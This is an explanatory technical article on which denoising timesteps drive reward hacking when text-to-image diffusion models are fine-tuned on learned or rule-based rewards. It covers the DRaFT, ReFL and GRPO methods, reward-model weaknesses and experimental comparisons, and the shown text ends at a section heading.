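# Which denoising timesteps drive reward hacking in diffusion fine-tuning

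## How is a diffusion model fine-tuned on a reward, and what is reward hacking?

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time, over some tens of steps. Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion and FLUX work this way, with a written prompt guiding each step. Developers first train the model on a very large collection of captioned images, so that it learns to produce similar pictures. Those pictures may still not please people or match every detail of a prompt, so developers often fine-tune the model in a second, shorter round of training. A scoring program grades the generated images, and the training pushes the model towards higher grades. The grade is called the reward. In many of these runs, the grades keep rising while the pictures get worse, which researchers call reward hacking. Different denoising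 steps determine different aspects of a picture, so some researchers have looked for the cause of reward hacking in particular steps.

### Noising and denoising

Training deliberately corrupts real images so that the network can learn to undo the corruption, as Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*. Take a clean image $x_0$ and a field $\epsilon$ of independent Gaussian random numbers of the same size. The noisy version at time $t$ is

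$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

As $t$ goes from 0 to its maximum $T$, the signal weight $\alpha_t$ falls from 1 to about 0 and the noise weight $\sigma_t$ rises from 0 to about 1. The network $\epsilon_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, is trained to predict the noise from $x_t$, the time $t$ and the prompt $c$ by minimizing the squared error. In most current text-to-image models $x_0$ is a latent, a compressed code that a separate decoder turns into pixels, but the formulas are the same.

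Once the network has supplied its estimate of $\epsilon$, only $x_0$ remains unknown in the equation, and one can solve for it:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sigma_t\, \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)}{\alpha_t}$$

The predicted clean image, $\hat{x}_0$, is the network's one-step guess at step $t$ of the finished image. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, write it as $\mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x_t]$, the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy image $x_t$. At high noise, many different images could have produced it, so the average is blurry. Near the end of sampling, $x_t$ already determines most of the finished image. At every step, DDIM, a standard sampling procedure, computes $\hat{x}_0$ and then mixes the predicted noise back in at a slightly lower level, $x_{t-1} = \alpha_{t-1}\hat{x}_0 + \sigma_{t-1}\epsilon_\theta$. The whole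 sequence from pure noise to finished image is called the sampling chain.

Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use a close relative, flow matching, which joins image and noise by a straight line:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

Here $x_1$ is the noise and $t$ runs from 0 to 1. This is the first formula with $\alpha_t = 1-t$ and $\sigma_t = t$, the case that *FlowID* (2026) lists as the most common. The network now predicts a velocity $v_\theta$, whose target is $x_1 - x_0$. The predicted clean image becomes $\hat{x}_0 = x_t - t\,v_\theta$, which equals $x_0$ exactly when $v_\theta$ matches its target. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) treats the diffusion and flow views as descriptions of the same evolution of probability distributions, so there is good reason to read experiments on the two kinds of model together.

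Papers number the denoising steps differently. In the formulas above, $t$ increases with noise, so sampling starts at the largest $t$ and counts down. Other papers count sampling steps up from the first, and some flow-matching papers put the noise at $t=0$ and the image at $t=1$. Even a single paper can mix conventions. *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a signal weight that vanishes as $t$ goes to 0, yet starts sampling from $x_T$, which it treats as pure noise. Its $t$ also counts the 50 DDIM steps, so its step 40 is step 800 on the thousand-step scale of training. The unambiguous names are high-noise steps for the first steps of sampling, when the image is still mostly static, and low-noise steps for the last ones, when it is nearly finished.

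### What the steps decide

Diffusion models are commonly said to form layout first and texture last, and the evidence for this is good. Yi and colleagues generated images from 2,600 prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and examined the cross-attention maps, which record how strongly each region of the image draws on each word of the prompt. At every step, they compared the outlines in these maps with the outlines in the finished image. The match improved steeply during the high-noise steps, and in their example each word's map already had the shape of its object after 10 of the 50 steps.

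Their explanation is based on spatial frequency. The low frequencies of an image contain its broad shapes, and the high frequencies contain its fine texture. Natural images have most of their power in the low frequencies, while Gaussian noise has equal power at all frequencies. Increasing noise therefore hides the texture early and the broad shapes only near the end, and denoising recovers them in the reverse order.

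Attention maps only show a correlation, so experiments that change something partway through the chain provide stronger evidence. *Localizing Object-level Shape Variations with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) describes an experiment that changed the word ⟨w⟩ in the prompt "Two ⟨w⟩ on the street" for part of the chain. Replacing "balls" with "pyramids" or "mugs" in the middle interval produced those objects in the layout of the ball picture, with the same background. A third word, introduced only in the last interval, changed the surface texture but not the shapes. The first interval controls layout, the second the shapes of objects, and the third fine detail. *Image Generation from Contextually-Contradictory Prompts* (2025) gives an example of how early decisions persist. For a prompt about a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday, the predicted clean images showed a night scene with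 a moon from the first steps on, because the model associates wolves and bats with night.

Yi and colleagues switched the prompt off partway through denoising and measured how similar the result was to the image generated with the prompt on throughout, where 1 means identical. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, keeping the prompt for the first 20 of 50 steps gave a similarity of 0.971, keeping it for the first ten gave 0.838, and using no prompt gave 0.539. On PixArt-Alpha, another text-to-image model, keeping it for 20 steps gave only 0.744, but with a different sampler that takes 25 steps, keeping it for ten (the same fraction) gave 0.911. The order of decisions looks robust, but the boundaries between stages shift with the model and the sampler, so a finding about "the last ten steps" of one system may not transfer to another.

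Colour fits the summary badly. The coarse colour of a region settles well before sampling ends, according to Santamaria, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications*. They built a tool on this fact: it decodes the predicted clean image partway through the chain, measures the colour of the target object, and nudges the latent towards the requested colour over the remaining steps. On FLUX it matched requested colour codes 81.20% of the time on one standard colour system, against 51.96% for the earlier method they compared. So colour is readable early and still movable late. The second half of that matters here, since garish saturation is among the best-known symptoms of reward hacking, and the low-noise steps evidently leave room for it. (The tool pushes on the latent from outside, though, which is a different thing from fine-tuning the network's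 weights.)

The derivation of the frequency argument in *CSFlow* (2026) assumes that noise is added to pixels. The paper warns that the link between denoising time and image frequency is not well defined in latent models, because positions in the latent need not correspond to positions in the image. The prompt-swapping experiments do not depend on that link.

### Two ways to train on a reward

Reward backpropagation treats the sampling chain as one long differentiable function. The method draws noise $x_T$, runs the chain with the current weights to get an image $x_0(x_T, c; \theta)$, and feeds the image to a reward network $r$. It then computes how $r$ would change with each pixel, carries that gradient back through the decoder and the denoising steps into $\theta$, and moves the weights uphill. The objective is

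$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{c,\,x_T}\big[\, r(x_0(x_T, c; \theta),\, c) \,\big]$$

ReFL, DRaFT, AlignProp and DRTune, the four methods that Kim and Sim compare, all belong to this family. The gradient gives detailed information about which pixels to change and in which direction, so training can be fast. But the reward has to be differentiable, and the model is trained directly on any quirks in the reward's gradient. Backpropagating through every step also takes a lot of memory, so several methods backpropagate through only the last few sampling steps (truncated backpropagation).

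Policy-gradient fine-tuning needs only the final number. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, set out the usual formulation, which borrows from reinforcement learning. The state is the prompt, the time and the current noisy image. The action is the next, slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$, which the sampler draws at random from the distribution $p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)$, and the reward arrives only when the image is complete. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the algorithm behind Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, the model generates a group of images for one prompt and gives each an advantage,

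$$A^i = \frac{R(x_0^i) - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation run over the group. The update makes the steps behind above-average images more probable and the steps behind below-average ones less so, through an importance ratio that compares each step's probability under the updated model and under the model that sampled it. Many methods also subtract a penalty of $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the fine-tuned model's distribution has drifted from the original's. Older members of the family include DDPO and DPOK.

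### The rewards

Asking people to grade every image during training is impractical, so most rewards are themselves neural networks that imitate human judgement. The recipe, as Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, starts from pairs of images for the same prompt and a record of which one a person preferred. The reward model $r$ then learns scores such that

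$$P(x^w \text{ preferred to } x^l) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(c,x^w) - r(c,x^l))}}$$

Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of 1 point means 73%, and a lead of 2 means 88%. The formula depends only on the difference between scores, so their zero point is arbitrary. A score of 22 from one reward model therefore cannot be compared with a score of 0.8 from another, and percentage changes in such scores mean little.

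Six rewards are common. Four build on CLIP or BLIP, networks trained on captioned images to relate pictures to text, and the other two apply rules to the output of a recognition program. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) identifies which network each of the four builds on.

| Reward | What it grades | How it gets the grade |
|---|---|---|
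| Aesthetic score | Visual appeal, without regard to the prompt | A small network on top of CLIP features |
| PickScore | Human preference, given the prompt | CLIP, fine-tuned on human choices |
| HPSv2 | Human preference, given the prompt | CLIP, fine-tuned on human choices |
| ImageReward | Human preference, given the prompt | BLIP, with attention between image and text |
| GenEval | Right objects, number, position and attributes | An object detector plus rules |
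| Text rendering (OCR) | Whether the requested words appear correctly | A text-recognition program |

He and colleagues point out that learned and rule-based rewards fail differently. A learned reward is accurate only on images like those it was trained on, and fine-tuning can quickly move the generator's images outside that range. A rule-based reward measures only one attribute, so a spelling reward gives a blurry storefront the maximum score if its sign is spelled correctly. Rule-based rewards also have no readily available gradient, so policy-gradient methods are the natural way to train on them.

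### Proxy, gold and reward hacking

Training maximizes a score called the proxy reward. The gold reward is the quality people want, which nobody can compute directly. Reward hacking occurs when the proxy reward rises while the gold reward stays flat or falls. Many papers call this reward overoptimization.

Definitions of reward hacking differ in what must happen to image quality. Kim and Sim count a rise in score without a corresponding gain in perceptual quality. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) is stricter, requiring that scores increase while humans judge the images to be worse. He et al. give a formal version, in which a proxy is hackable with respect to the original model if some model that maximizes the proxy has a lower true reward than the original. This definition concerns perfect optimization, which no real run reaches. In practice, people compare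 the model before and after a fixed amount of training, so whether they find reward hacking can depend on when they stop.

Fine-tuning can greatly amplify errors in a proxy reward. When training maximizes the proxy $\tilde{R}$ minus a KL penalty with weight $\beta$, the optimal model generates image $x$ with probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{\tilde{R}(x)/\beta}$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model. If the original model produces two images equally often and the proxy reward is 0.3 higher for the uglier one, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the optimal model produces the uglier image about 20 times as often as the other. A weaker penalty makes this ratio larger. When the proxy and gold rewards rank the two images the same way, the same exponential makes the better image more frequent.

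Such misrankings are common. Hong and colleagues tested reward models on 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with visible defects such as duplicated limbs. HPS scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs, barely better than chance. The aesthetic score did so in only 84 pairs, and ImageReward in 133, with seven ties. A generator that learns to produce mangled hands therefore loses almost no reward under HPS. Their training runs used Janus-Pro, which is not a diffusion model, but this test involves only the reward models, so it applies to diffusion fine-tuning as well.

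Kim and Sim propose that reward hacking works more like an adversarial attack, in which a tiny change to an image fools a classifier. They argue that hacking exploits places where the reward is steep, so a slight change to the image raises the score a lot without a visible improvement. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 and found that steepness correlated with lower PickScore (−0.80) and lower ImageReward (−0.67). Steepness and these scores can both drift during training, so the correlation is only suggestive.

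### A run in which the proxy rose and quality fell

He and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GRPO and no KL penalty. They trained one model on text rendering for 600 training steps and another on GenEval for 2,000. They scored both models on rewards not used in training.

| Score | Original model | Trained on text rendering | Trained on GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text rendering | 0.58 | **0.93** (proxy) | 0.60 |
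| GenEval | 0.63 | 0.52 | **0.95** (proxy) |
| Aesthetic score | 5.07 | 4.67 | 4.80 |
| PickScore | 22.40 | 21.82 | 21.92 |
| ImageReward | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| CLIPScore (match to prompt) | 28.2 | 27.9 | 28.4 |
| HPSv3 (a successor to HPSv2) | 9.70 | 8.11 | 6.73 |
| Variety among images for one prompt | 21.84 | 18.15 | 15.6 |

In the text-rendering run, the proxy rose from 0.58 to 0.93 and every other score fell. The signs in the images are legible, but the images are noisy, with blurred backgrounds and visual artifacts. In the GenEval run, CLIPScore rose slightly, as one would expect from training on whether the right objects are present, but HPSv3 and variety fell furthest there. The fall can be avoided. With a light KL penalty, and without dividing by the standard deviation in the advantage, text rendering reached 0.86 in the same 600 steps, and HPSv3 ended at 9.89, slightly above the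 original model. These runs can't show the effect of individual denoising steps, because the training objective averaged over all of them.

### How researchers estimate the gold reward

Most papers, like the table, use scores held out of training in place of the gold reward. As Kim and Sim acknowledge, this works only if the held-out score makes up for the proxy's weaknesses. HPSv2, PickScore and the aesthetic score are all built on CLIP, so they may well share weaknesses. When Hong and colleagues trained on HPS, object correctness and agreement with the prompt dropped but the aesthetic score rose, so using it as the gold reward would have hidden the problem.

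Held-out scores can also disagree with one another. Kim and Sim trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with DRaFT-LV, a variant of DRaFT. On DrawBench, a standard set of test prompts, the HPSv2.1 score rose from 24.02 to 25.59 and ImageReward rose from −0.147 to −0.062, while PickScore fell from 21.02 to 20.96. On their second prompt set, both held-out scores rose. Kim and Sim describe the outcome as mild reward hacking, with the proxy up and the auxiliary rewards down, but their results are more mixed than that. Whether the run counts as hacking depends on which held-out score one trusts, and a 0.06 drop in PickScore is weak evidence.

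GARDO, the method that He and colleagues propose against hacking, penalizes images whose proxy score looks suspiciously high relative to their aesthetic score and ImageReward. Their evaluation then includes those two among the "unseen" metrics, although they are not quite held out for GARDO. HPSv3 and PickScore are fairer tests of the method. The runs in the table above did not use GARDO, so this overlap does not affect their falling scores.

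Human ratings come closer to the gold reward but are expensive to collect. Raters usually see two images for the same prompt, one from each model, and pick the better one. Each model's share of wins estimates how often people prefer it. Kim and Sim used 17 raters and concede that their study was too small for firm conclusions. Few papers run a larger one, so what the field knows about hacking depends heavily on using reward models to evaluate other reward models.

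Loss of variety, also known as mode collapse, has to be measured separately. A fine-tuned model can produce nearly the same attractive picture for every noise seed, but per-image scores won't show this, and a rater who compares one pair at a time won't notice it. He and colleagues measured variety by turning each image in a group into a feature vector with DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network, and averaging the distances between all pairs. The last row of the table shows this average, which fell from 21.84 to 15.6 for the model trained on GenEval.

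## What does it mean to say that a denoising step drives reward hacking?

Researchers blame different steps for reward hacking, and they could all be right because they are making different claims. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) locates most of it at the low-noise steps. *Avoiding mode collapse in diffusion models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning* (Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar, 2024) traces the loss of variety to overoptimization at the high-noise steps. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) attributes hacking to the common practice of scoring only the finished image and giving that score to every step.

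Saying that a denoising step drives reward hacking can mean three things, and each needs its own experiment. It can mean that training the network on that step produces the hacking. It can mean that the fine-tuned network behaves differently at that step in a way that spoils the image. It can also mean that the reward signal sent to that step during training is wrong.

### Three claims and their tests

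One can test whether training on a step produces hacking by fine-tuning several copies of the same model, each on only one interval of the chain, then generating images with each copy in the ordinary way and checking which copies hack. Shen and colleagues did this on FLUX with three intervals. If the copy trained on low-noise steps hacks, training on those steps is enough to cause hacking under that reward, but it may not be necessary. To test whether it is necessary, one has to train another copy on all the other steps and see whether the hacking goes away.

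Checking whether a step spoils the image takes less compute, because it requires no further training. The test is to generate an image with the fine-tuned weights for some denoising steps and the original weights for the rest. With LoRA, this only requires switching the added weights on and off. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) did this with Stable Diffusion 1.4. If the hacked look disappears when the original weights handle the last ten steps, it depended on what the fine-tuned network did in those steps.

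Barceló and colleagues ran a version of this test on a model that samples in 40 steps. They started each image with the fine-tuned weights and switched to the original weights after 2, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 30 steps. They compared the predicted clean images by cosine distance and found that most of the difference arose in the high-noise steps. But cosine distance only measures how much the images changed, and a fine-tuned model that had genuinely improved would also differ from the original. Detecting hacking requires scoring the images from the mixed chains on both the proxy and a held-out measure.

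The claim about the reward signal is the hardest to test, partly because the signal can be "wrong" in two senses. It may incorrectly measure how a step affects the proxy reward, or it may measure that effect correctly when the proxy differs from the gold reward.

*Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested for the misreporting kind of error in a two-dimensional toy problem, where the correct signal can be calculated exactly. Methods that score a one-step prediction gave badly biased signals at high noise. Policy-gradient estimates, which run the chain to the end, were unbiased but needed many more samples. The experiment involved no flaw in the reward, so it shows which signals are inaccurate but not whether the inaccuracy causes hacking.

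For a real image model, there is no exact answer to which denoising steps drive reward hacking. A practical approach is to start the original and fine-tuned models from the same noise, decode the predicted clean image at every step, and look for the step where the proxy score and the visible quality diverge. This comparison is easy to misread. *Flash-DMD* (2025) points out that the common reward models were trained on finished images and don't account for the denoising step, so their scores for a blurry prediction at high noise may mean little. Intermediate predictions can also show content that the finished image lacks. In an example from *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models* (2025), SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model, was prompted for a dog and a cat on a sofa. A cat's face appeared in an intermediate prediction, but the finished image contained only the dog.

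That paper studies distilled models, which are trained to sample in very few steps. It does not cover reward fine-tuning, but its order of work is a good one. The predicted clean images suggested that distilled models determine the structure of an image almost immediately after the first step. The researchers treated this as a hypothesis and then tested it with causal experiments on the first step.

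One could also argue that no denoising step is to blame. In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) prove that if a model can represent any distribution, maximizing expected reward without a penalty eventually makes it produce only the highest-scoring image for each prompt. This holds for any reward, even a perfect one, as long as a single image scores highest. Clark and colleagues had instead taken hacking as a sign of deficiencies in existing rewards. But the proof describes the end point of unlimited training, and real runs stop long before it, so the choice of which steps to train could still determine how fast a model loses variety and what else goes wrong along the way.

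### What can mislead

The network uses the same weights at every step, so an update computed at one value of $t$ affects all the others. Clark and colleagues trained through only the last few sampling steps and found that the whole chain had changed. A copy trained on low-noise steps may therefore introduce defects at high-noise steps, so the training test and the weight-switching test can point to opposite ends of the chain even if both are sound. Weight-switching may also cause some defects itself, because the original weights start from a half-finished image of a kind they would rarely have produced.

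Updates also differ in size from step to step. Lee and colleagues compare many methods by calculating $h(t)$, the factor by which each method multiplies the reward's gradient at step $t$. For truncated backpropagation, $h(t)$ is zero outside the last $K$ steps. Many other methods that use the reward's gradient also concentrate on the low-noise steps, while the newer policy-gradient methods concentrate on the high-noise steps. A run that nominally trains on all steps may therefore train mostly on a few of them. In an interval test, a copy can show little reward hacking just because the method barely changed it.

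Then there is the question of what a quarter of the chain is. Shen and colleagues define their intervals by noise level, so that the last interval covers the lowest 25% of noise levels. Samplers for flow models such as FLUX usually don't space their steps evenly over the noise levels. They apply a shift $s$, which turns an evenly spaced position $u$ between 0 and 1 into the noise level

$$t = \frac{s\,u}{1 + (s-1)\,u}$$

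With $s = 3$, $u = 0.5$ gives $t = 0.75$ and $u = 0.1$ gives $t = 0.25$. About 25 of 50 sampling steps then fall in the noisiest quarter of the noise levels, and only about 5 fall in the cleanest quarter. "The last quarter" could mean those 5 steps or the last 12 or 13 steps, which start at a noise level of about 0.5.

Unequal proxy gain is probably the most damaging confound, because a model that has barely changed hasn't hacked much either. Barceló and colleagues fine-tuned a face generator using the aesthetic score as the proxy. They compared DDPO on the whole chain with their own method, HRF, which applies DDPO only from a chosen step to the end of the chain. HRF picks its starting steps from windows fixed in advance, and a variant, HRF-D, picks them during training. They measured variety by the Vendi score, roughly the effective number of distinct images in a sample, computed on CLIP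 features.

| Model | Aesthetic score (proxy) | Gain | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.11 | – | 10.34 |
| DDPO | 5.55 | 0.44 | 4.55 |
| HRF | 5.18 | 0.07 | 9.89 |
| HRF-D | 5.41 | 0.30 | 9.59 |

They aimed for similar rewards and describe the methods as on par. But HRF kept nearly all of the original variety while making only about a sixth of DDPO's proxy gain, and a DDPO model trained less might have done the same. HRF-D's result is harder to dismiss, because it made about two thirds of DDPO's gain with an eighth of the loss of variety. However, it used a learning rate 30 times as high, so the two runs differ in more than their denoising steps. The best evidence for HRF-D comes from another task, which rewards images that compress badly as JPEG files. HRF-D raised that reward from 17.26 to 38.77 and DDPO only to 21.59, yet HRF-D ended with the higher Vendi score, 10.30 against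 8.63. Unequal proxy gain can't explain HRF-D's greater variety here, because HRF-D also gained more reward.

### Comparing at equal proxy gain

The remedy is to save checkpoints throughout each run, plot each checkpoint's gold score against its proxy score, and compare the curves at proxy values that every run reaches. If the curve for high-noise training lies above the curve for low-noise training, high-noise training lost less quality for the same proxy gain. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with others this way and reports 3.88% to 81.42% more variety at matched reward and 14.38% to 56.45% more reward at matched variety. The matched-reward figures are easier to interpret because reward scores have an arbitrary zero point.

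Curves take more compute to produce than single points. Jena and colleagues generated more than 149,600 images for each combination of model and reward to draw theirs. In their setup, each KL penalty strength needed a separate training run of 32 hours on an H100 graphics processor, which may be one reason many papers report a single checkpoint. Using several checkpoints from one run adds little compute by comparison. Clark and colleagues used them to measure how a model trained on HPSv2 scored on PickScore at different stages of training.

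Training on one interval may never reach the proxy gain that another interval reaches easily. Matching the two on proxy gain then limits the comparison to lower gains and can miss the hacking, which tends to appear at high gains.

### An illustration with two variables

This example is an illustration, not a model of any real system. Let $a$ be an improvement in layout, which only the high-noise steps can change, and $b$ a change in texture, which only the low-noise steps can change. Both start at 0. The proxy reward is $a + b$. The gold reward is $a + b - b^2$, because people like a small increase in texture but dislike a large one, and the proxy does not include this penalty.

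The table compares three ways of raising the proxy by exactly 1. The last column shows what happens if the term the proxy omits is $a^2$ instead.

| What changes | $a$ | $b$ | Gold, if the proxy overlooks $b^2$ | Gold, if the proxy overlooks $a^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Layout only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the gold reward omits $b^2$, the low-noise steps appear to drive reward hacking, because training them alone raises the proxy by 1 and leaves the gold reward unchanged. If the gold reward omits $a^2$ instead, the high-noise steps appear to drive it to the same degree. The chain, the training method and the proxy are the same in both cases. Only the gold reward differs, and nothing in the training run depends on it.

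The same example shows how the confounds work. In the version with $b^2$ missing, a texture-only run stopped at a proxy gain of 0.4 has a gold reward of $0.4 - 0.16 = 0.24$. A layout-only run stopped at a proxy gain of 0.2 has a gold reward of 0.2. Comparing them at these different proxy gains favours texture, although layout has the higher gold reward at every equal proxy gain. Stopping time also matters, because the gold reward of the texture-only run rises to 0.25 at $b = 0.5$ before falling back to 0. If shared weights made training on low-noise steps move layout and texture equally, the interval test would give a gold reward of 0.75, although the true effect of texture alone is 0.

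The proxy rises by 1 for each unit of $b$, and the low-noise steps receive exactly that signal throughout training. The gold reward changes at the rate $1 - 2b$, which turns negative once $b$ passes 0.5. From then on, the signal still matches the proxy, but it pushes texture in the direction that lowers the gold reward.

Real rewards do appear to overlook different things. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that training on human-preference rewards tends to collapse images into recurring styles, colours and templates, and that training on rule-based rewards does more severe damage, such as simplified or missing backgrounds. Clark and colleagues rewarded a model for animal pictures that a classifier would label as cats, whatever animal the prompt named. The model added cat-like textures while leaving the shapes mostly unchanged, which is an almost pure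 case of texture hacking. A missing background is closer to a layout failure, which suggests the high-noise steps, while a fur texture suggests the low-noise ones. These are rough guesses from appearance, and colour is hard to place this way because it can still change until late in the chain.

Several groups have also found that the most useful steps vary with the reward. Barceló and colleagues found that lower-noise windows worked better for the aesthetic score, and higher-noise windows worked better for the two rewards based on JPEG file size. Lee and colleagues concentrated compute on the high-noise steps for GenEval and reached a score of 0.97 with an estimated fifth of the training compute reported for an earlier method. *ReCAST* (2026) gives each reward its own weighting over the steps during training. Most of this evidence concerns which steps raise the proxy most easily. In the example,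 that would be like learning whether $a$ or $b$ is easier to change, which doesn't tell us whether the missing term is $a^2$ or $b^2$. The steps that drive hacking can depend on what the reward overlooks, so an experiment that finds that low-noise steps drive it under PickScore doesn't settle the question for GenEval.

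## What happens when the reward gradient reaches only the last sampling steps?

Truncated backpropagation was introduced to save memory and time, but limiting the gradient to the last few sampling steps also raised the reward faster. By those steps, the image's layout and object shapes are mostly settled, so the training signal comes only from changes to a nearly finished image. If training on low-noise steps causes hacking, these methods are a natural place to look for it.

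### One algorithm with four stopping points

Clark and colleagues call their method DRaFT (direct reward fine-tuning). They write DRaFT, its two cheaper variants and ReFL (reward feedback learning), which Xu and colleagues had published earlier in 2023, as a single algorithm. Steps count down from 50, where the image is pure noise, to 1, the last step. One round of training goes like this:

1. Choose a stopping step.
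2. Draw a prompt and a field of random noise, and start denoising.
3. On reaching the stopping step, mark the current noisy image as a constant. This "stop-gradient" leaves the image itself unchanged, but the gradient calculation will later go no further back than this point.
4. Finish the chain and score the finished image. ReFL instead leaves the chain at the stopping step and scores the predicted clean image.
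5. Compute how the score would change with each weight, and move the weights uphill.

(The printed algorithm subtracts the gradient in its final line. This must be a slip, since the method maximizes the reward.)

The methods differ mainly in the first step.

| Method | Stopping step | What the reward grades | Steps that receive a gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRaFT | 50 | The finished image | All 50 |
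| DRaFT-K | K | The finished image | The last K |
| DRaFT-LV | 1 | The finished image and re-noised copies of it | The last one, several times over |
| ReFL | Random, from 1 to 20 | The predicted clean image at that step | One of the last 20 |

DRaFT-1 runs the network 50 times to generate an image but learns from only the last run. DRaFT-LV (for "low variance") learns more from each image by adding a little fresh noise to the finished image, having the network remove it, scoring the result and adding its gradient to the total. With two such copies per image, Clark and colleagues found it about twice as efficient as DRaFT-1 for around 10% more compute. Restricting ReFL's random range to the last step makes it the same as DRaFT-1, because the clean image predicted at that step is the finished image.

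To fit the full version in memory, Clark and colleagues trained only LoRA weights and used gradient checkpointing, which saves only the noisy image at each step and recalculates everything else during the backward pass. DRaFT-1 doesn't need checkpointing.

### What truncation leaves out

The finished image depends on the weights through every step of the chain, so the full gradient is a sum with one term per step. Truncation keeps the terms for the last K steps:

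$$\nabla_\theta r \approx \sum_{t=1}^{K} \frac{\partial r}{\partial x_0}\;\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial x_{t-1}}\;\frac{\partial x_{t-1}}{\partial \theta}$$

The last factor is how much the output of step $t$ changes when the weights change and the step's input stays the same. The middle factor carries that change through the remaining steps to the finished image. The sum is exact when K = 50.

The middle factor is a product of $t-1$ matrices, one for each remaining step, so it can grow very fast as $t$ increases. If every step magnified a disturbance by 10%, for example, the term for step 10 would grow by a factor of $1.1^9 \approx 2.4$ and the term for step 50 by $1.1^{49} \approx 107$. The terms for the high-noise steps, and any errors in them, would then dominate the gradient.

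The gradient for the last step contains no product over later steps, because the finished image is the clean image predicted at that step. A change in the network's noise prediction therefore changes the image by only $\sigma_1/\alpha_1$ times as much. Since $\sigma_1$ is close to 0, DRaFT-1 learns from very small adjustments to an image that is almost done. The small gradients need not slow training, because Clark and colleagues use a version of the Adam optimizer, which rescales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients.

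In Lee and colleagues' framework, every method trains the network towards the original model's output plus a push in the direction of higher reward. DRaFT and DRaFT-K use the same push, except that DRaFT-K sets it to zero outside the last K steps. Within those steps, the push comes from the finished image, so blurry predictions don't distort it. ReFL takes its push from the predicted clean image and assumes that a change in the noisy image produces a proportional change in that prediction. ReFL probably avoids the worst of the bias by drawing only from the last 20 steps, since one-step signals are least reliable at high noise.

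The network's behaviour can change at the untrained steps even though they contribute no gradient. In DRaFT-K, only weight decay holds these steps to the original model, by pulling every LoRA weight towards zero.

### Shorter gradients reach higher rewards

Clark and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPSv2 for 10,000 training steps at each of five values of K, always sampling in 50 steps. They then averaged the HPSv2 score over four categories of test prompts: animation, concept art, paintings and photos.

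| Model | HPSv2 (proxy) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2695 | – |
| DRaFT, K = 50 | 0.3033 | 0.0338 |
| DRaFT, K = 30 | 0.3116 | 0.0421 |
| DRaFT, K = 10 | 0.3431 | 0.0736 |
| DRaFT, K = 5 | 0.3500 | 0.0805 |
| DRaFT, K = 1 | 0.3467 | 0.0772 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.3536 | 0.0841 |
| ReFL | 0.3427 | 0.0732 |

Backpropagating through the whole chain produced less than half the gain of backpropagating through only the last step (K = 1). Differences below K = 10 were small. K = 5 did slightly better than K = 1, but the scores have no error bars, so the order of those two may not be meaningful. A smaller experiment with the aesthetic score as the reward and 45 animal names as prompts gave similar results, with performance falling as K rose past 10.

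Clark and colleagues were surprised that the exact gradient did not work best, and they attribute this to exploding gradients. The size of the gradient grew with K, as it would if the long products were magnifying disturbances. They also tested gradient clipping, which scales a gradient down whenever its overall size exceeds a limit, using PickScore as the reward and limits from 0.001 to 1,000. For K = 50, tight limits improved training substantially and loose ones impeded it. For K = 1, the limit made almost no difference. Adam already compensates for gradients that are uniformly large, so the harm probably comes from occasional spikes, which a tight limit removes.

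Clipping did not fully close the gap, though. Clark and colleagues clipped gradients in all their experiments, including the one that gave the weak K = 50 result in the table. Another of their experiments also suggests that exploding gradients only partly explain the gap. They trained a second network to predict the final reward from any step of the chain, and used its gradient to improve each step separately (a technique called deterministic policy gradient), which covers the whole chain without a long product. This did better than K = 50 but not as well as the truncated versions. One difficulty was that the second network predicted poorly at high noise, where the final reward is hardest to foresee.

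The gradient's direction changes with K, as does its size. Clark and colleagues measured the angle between the K = 1 gradient and the gradients for longer K, and found them nearly perpendicular above K = 30. The full gradient would therefore change the weights in a way almost unrelated to the K = 1 gradient. The measurement doesn't show why. The high-noise steps may call for different changes from the low-noise ones, which would matter a good deal for reward hacking. The exploded terms could also be mostly noise, since two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular.

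### The whole chain changes anyway

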